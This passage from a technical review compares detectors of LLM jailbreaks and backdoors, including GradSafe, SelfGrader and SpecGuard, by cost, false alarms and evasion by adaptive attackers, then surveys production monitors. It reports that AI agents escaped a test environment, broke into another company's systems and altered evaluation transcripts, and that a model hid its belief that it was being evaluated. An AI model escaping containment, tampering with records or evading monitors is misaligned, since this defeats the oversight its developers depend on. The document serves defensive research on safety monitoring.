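| Guardrail | Let through | Successful | Added time | Added memory |
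|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10.0% | – | – |
| GradSafe | 63% | 9.8% | 3.2 s | 50.6 GB |
| Gradient Cuff | 8% | 2.4% | 39.8 s | 1.8 GB |
| Llama Guard | 70% | 9.2% | 0.7 s | 22.2 GB |
| WildGuard (a separate safety model) | 39% | 6.3% | 4.8 s | 22.7 GB |
| GuardReasoner (a safety model that reasons in writing) | 24% | 4.5% | 11.9 s | 15.3 GB |
| SelfGrader | 3% | 0.1% | 0.8 s | 0.6 GB |

The extra data GradSafe has to hold in memory would not fit on one of the 48 GB graphics cards used in the test. Gradient Cuff needs little extra memory because it reuses the model that is already loaded, but it would make a user wait 40 seconds for a reply that normally takes less than one second.

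Some of these figures depend on the implementation. The arithmetic for a forward and backward pass on a short prompt should take such a card well under a second, so most of GradSafe's 3.2 seconds is probably spent moving the gradient in memory and comparing its many slices. The same test recorded 10.3 seconds for Prompt Guard, a classifier with only 86 million parameters. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), an earlier review of jailbreak guardrails, found Prompt Guard's delay negligible. That review used faster processors, on which most guardrails added no more than about half a second, but Gradient Cuff was still among the slowest.

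GradSafe's detection results are a bigger concern than its speed. Wang and colleagues tested nine kinds of attack on Llama 3 8B. GradSafe blocked 36% of the prompts, but the average attack success rate fell only from 23.7% to 22.4%, because it mostly blocked attacks that would have failed anyway. DrAttack, which splits a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, is the clearest case. GradSafe blocked 58 of the 100 DrAttack prompts, but 10 still succeeded, the same number as with no guardrail. If GradSafe had blocked the prompts that work without a guardrail at the same rate as the rest, only about four would have succeeded. This fits the idea that GradSafe relies on the model's own tendency to refuse.

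Gradient Cuff did much better in the review, lowering the average attack success rate to 14.8%. WildGuard lowered it to 14.3% and GuardReasoner to 13.5%, both without using gradients. Relative to other guardrails, Gradient Cuff did best against X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan and adapt an attack over many turns. X-Teaming succeeded 64% of the time against Gradient Cuff and at least 85% of the time against every other guardrail.

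That protection came with many false alarms. Gradient Cuff blocked 8.3% of ordinary instructions from the AlpacaEval collection, the highest rate of any guardrail in the review. Wang and colleagues also scored the guardrails on OR-Bench, a collection of harmless prompts that look toxic. The scores run from 0 for the worst guardrail, which had a false-positive rate of 22.1%, to 1 for the best. GradSafe's score of 0.86 implies a false-positive rate of at least 3%, and Gradient Cuff's 0.55 implies at least about 10%.

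### Jailbreak signals from the forward pass

SelfGrader, the method with the best results in the table, asks the model to grade the prompt. The instructions include example prompts with grades. The detector does not wait for a written answer. It reads the probabilities of the number tokens from 0 to 100 at the first position of the reply and computes the average grade. It does this once for how harmful the prompt is and once for how harmless, then combines the two:

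score = [harm grade + (100 − harmlessness grade)] / 2

A prompt with a harm grade of 80 and a harmlessness grade of 30 scores 75, and the detector blocks anything above 50. Removing the harmlessness grade raised the false-positive rate from 1.9% to 29.3%, and removing the harm grade raised the share of attacks let through from 2.5% to 48.5%.

SelfGrader's developers ran these tests themselves, using harmless prompts from four standard collections, including school mathematics and programming problems. GradSafe also looked excellent on clean harmless data until Sheta and colleagues tested it on real conversations, so SelfGrader's 1.9% may not hold in deployment either.

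The first-token confidence test in *LLM Jailbreak Detection for (Almost) Free!* takes even less computation, but the raw confidence is unreliable. On the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna, its AUROC was 0.05 for AutoDAN prompts, because the model was more confident on attacks than on harmless prompts. The method therefore adds a short instruction such as "You are a good Assistant" before the prompt and flattens the predicted probabilities before taking the highest one. These changes raised the AUROC on the same test to 0.94. The method beat GradSafe on all six models for both AutoDAN and a set of hand-written attacks, by margins of 0.003 to 0.155.

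### A nearly free signal for backdoors

The strongest gradient-based detector for backdoors is functional attribution, which took 12 to 26 seconds per prompt. *SpecGuard* (Wen, Salem et al., 2026) instead uses a by-product of speculative decoding, which many services already use to speed up their models. A small draft model proposes the next few tokens, and the large target model checks them all in one forward pass. The target model accepts tokens to which it also assigns high probability and replaces the first one it rejects.

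SpecGuard records how often the target accepts the draft's tokens. At any position, the chance of acceptance is

acceptance = Σ over tokens of min(target probability, draft probability)

Suppose the draft model gives "The", "I" and "Here" probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the target model normally gives them 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, the chance of acceptance is 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.9. If a trigger changes the target's probabilities to 0.05, 0.9 and 0.05, the chance falls to 0.05 + 0.2 + 0.05 = 0.3. The draft model doesn't have the backdoor, so it keeps proposing normal text while the target switches to the attacker's reply.

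SpecGuard's AUROC was between 0.929 and 0.974 on four kinds of backdoor in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At a threshold that caught 95% of triggered prompts, it also flagged 3.3% to 9.7% of clean ones. Keenan and colleagues reported higher AUROCs for functional attribution, mostly above 0.98, but on different models and backdoors. SpecGuard needs no extra forward pass if the service already uses speculative decoding.

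The strength of the signal depends on how much the backdoored reply differs from normal text. When the backdoor made the model write ordinary-looking code that silently turned off a security check, the AUROC was still 0.927. When it made the model promote a brand in conversations about technology, the AUROC was only 0.572. SpecGuard also needs part of the reply before it can classify a prompt, so a service that shows replies as the model writes them may detect the backdoor only after the user has seen some of the output.

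Wen and colleagues also prove a limit on how well an attacker can hide:

drop in acceptance ≥ (attack success rate × size of the change in output) − 2 × (normal mismatch between draft and target)

The size of the change and the mismatch both run from 0 to 1. In one set of tests, the average acceptance on clean prompts was 0.657, which makes the normal mismatch 0.343. The guarantee then applies only when the first product exceeds 0.686, so it covers only backdoors that work often and change the output drastically.

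The tests against adaptive attackers show the same weakness. In one of Wen and colleagues' settings, the backdoor still worked 92% of the time while the AUROC fell to 0.557, which is close to guessing. They nonetheless conclude that no attacker who knew the draft model achieved both high success and low detectability.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Most of these tests use roughly as many attacks as harmless prompts, or more. In a real service, attacks may be rare, and a false-positive rate that looks modest in a benchmark can then produce far more false alarms than detections. For an attack rate π, a detection rate r and a false-positive rate f, the share of alarms that are real is

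πr / [πr + (1 − π)f]

GradSafe's best setting on real conversations caught 51% of human-written attacks at a false-positive rate of 10%. If 100 of a service's 100,000 conversations were attacks, at those rates it would catch 51 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms, so about one alarm in 197 would be real. That is better than chance, since picking the same number of conversations at random would find about ten attacks. But a reviewer who spent two minutes on each alarm would need about 335 hours to check them all.

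The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05% for half of the alarms to be real at the same detection rate, but a stricter threshold also misses more attacks. At the 1% threshold that Tehabsim and colleagues tested on Llama-2, GradSafe would raise about 1,020 alarms, of which 22 would be real attacks.

### A gradient check as a second stage

An operator could screen every conversation with a method that needs little computation, and compute gradients only for those it flags. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations are attacks, and the screen catches 90% of attacks with a 10% false-positive rate. It would flag 90 attacks and 9,990 harmless conversations. At GradSafe's measured 3.2 seconds per check, checking each flagged conversation once would take about 9 hours of compute time, compared with about 90 hours for all 100,000. Checking every turn separately, as GradSafe's best setting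 does, would multiply both figures.

If the two detectors make independent errors, the gradient check catches 51% of the attacks it receives and repeats only 10% of the screen's false alarms. It repeats many more false alarms if both detectors react to the same harmless material, such as violent fiction.

| Arrangement | Attacks caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
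| Gradient check alone | 51 | 9,990 | 0.5% |
| Screen alone | 90 | 9,990 | 0.9% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 46 | 999 | 4.4% |
| Both must flag, half of the screen's false alarms repeat | 46 | 4,995 | 0.9% |
| Either can flag, independent errors | 95 | 18,981 | 0.5% |

If the two detectors' errors are independent, the second stage removes nine out of ten false alarms but also dismisses nearly half of the attacks that the screen caught. If it still flags half of the screen's false alarms, it does no better than discarding half of the alarms at random. Letting either detector raise an alarm catches five more attacks than the screen alone, but it adds almost 9,000 false alarms and requires computing a gradient for nearly every conversation.

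The gradient check also has to outperform a simpler option, which is to make the screen stricter. Suppose each detector's scores follow one bell curve for harmless conversations and another of the same width for attacks. With a threshold strict enough to lower its false-positive rate to 1%, the screen alone would catch 59 attacks, compared with 46 for the two-stage system, with the same 999 false alarms and no gradients.

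A better design would combine the two scores instead of two yes-or-no decisions, so that a very suspicious score from one detector can make up for a borderline score from the other. Under the same assumptions, the best weighted sum of the scores catches about 71 attacks at a false-positive rate of 1% if the scores are independent within each group, and about 63 if their correlation is 0.25. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches 59, the same as the screen alone, because the best weight for the gradient score is then almost zero.

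A weak second detector helps only if its errors are fairly independent of the first one's. The guardrail comparisons report each detector's errors separately, so they don't show whether those errors overlap. The DrAttack result is discouraging because it suggests GradSafe fails on the same prompts as the model's own safety training. A screen that uses the same model's activations may well fail on those prompts too. A screen based on a different model, or on the text of the reply, seems more likely to make different mistakes.

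The case for gradient signals is somewhat better for backdoors, where functional attribution is more accurate than GradSafe is on jailbreaks. If SpecGuard screened 100,000 prompts and caught 95% of 100 triggered ones, it would flag between about 3,400 and 9,800 prompts. At 12 seconds each, functional attribution could check the flagged prompts in 11 to 33 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 100,000. The two methods' errors may be less closely related because SpecGuard detects unusual replies, while functional attribution detects unusual dependence on the parameters. But both could still wrongly flag a clean prompt with an odd reply.

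### What developers run in production

OpenAI has described a monitor that reads its models' chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's report on the incident, quoted in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the monitor OpenAI now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it was not running at the time.

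A monitor of this kind depends on accurate transcripts. Henry also reports that investigators from METR, an AI evaluation group, found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists several safeguards for the company's internal use of its models, including automated monitoring after the fact, reviews of code changes, restricted environments and classifiers that can block an action. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the report's arguments about these safeguards for METR, using only the internal version. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

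Developers have also begun to monitor the internals of their models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team expects outputs and written reasoning to become less informative as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so the team is working on monitors that inspect activations. Anthropic already runs some production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, though the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

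*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model writes a description of an activation, and a second tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which pushes the first model to describe the information in the activation. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations encoded a belief that it was being evaluated, but its output did not mention this.

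These accounts describe monitors that use text, activations and trained classifiers. They are not detailed enough to show whether any developer also computes per-example gradients in production.

Gradients can also contribute to monitoring without a backward pass for each input. The Jacobian lens, another Anthropic tool, shows which concepts a model represents at its middle layers. It is built from Jacobians, tables of derivatives that describe how later parts of the network respond to changes in a layer's activations. The lens averages these over many token positions to produce one fixed linear map per layer (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026, *Circuits Updates*). The developer runs the backward passes once, and reading a new input then takes only a matrix multiplication on its activations. The lens is not an anomaly detector, and averaging discards what is specific to each input, but a detector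 built this way would need little enough computation to run on all traffic.

### Where a gradient check could be useful

Audits of stored conversations are probably the most practical use at present. Nobody is waiting for a reply, so a delay of 3 or even 30 seconds matters less, and the auditor can run the test on a separate copy of the model. The auditor also doesn't need a fixed threshold, because a team with time to read 200 conversations can read the 200 with the highest scores. Because the log contains the model's reply, the auditor can compute the gradient for that reply instead of for "Sure", as functional attribution does with its losses. This might help with gradual attacks, in which the user's messages look innocent, but it would need testing.

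Screening fine-tuning data is another reasonable use, since training computes gradients anyway and the examples come with labels. Low prevalence is a problem here too. If 100 of 100,000 examples were poisoned and an influence ranking worked as well as Thota and Nilizadeh's, the developer would have to check 20,000 examples to find about 80 poisoned ones.

A gradient test is a poor choice as the only filter for blocking prompts. At a false-positive rate of 10%, it would refuse thousands of harmless requests for every few dozen attacks it stopped, and GradSafe's record suggests that many of those attacks would have failed anyway. An attacker could also use the refusals to learn what gets through. Anthropic tests its biological-weapons classifiers against this kind of persistent search. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company pays outsiders who find jailbreaks and has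 built an automated system to look for them. A gradient filter would need similar testing before anyone relied on it to block requests.

Whatever the use, operators should set the threshold using their service's own traffic. For a second stage, that means conversations the first stage has already flagged, because their false-alarm rate may be much higher than that of ordinary conversations. Estimating a very low false-positive rate also takes a lot of data. At a rate of 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 harmless conversations contains only about ten false alarms, so chance can easily shift the estimate by a third. Real attacks in the sample can also make the threshold too high. If attacks make up 0.1% of the traffic and the operator wants to flag 0.05%, the highest scores may belong mostly to attacks.

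After each model update, the operator should recompute the references, reset the threshold, and rerun a fixed set of known attacks along with a recent sample of harmless traffic.
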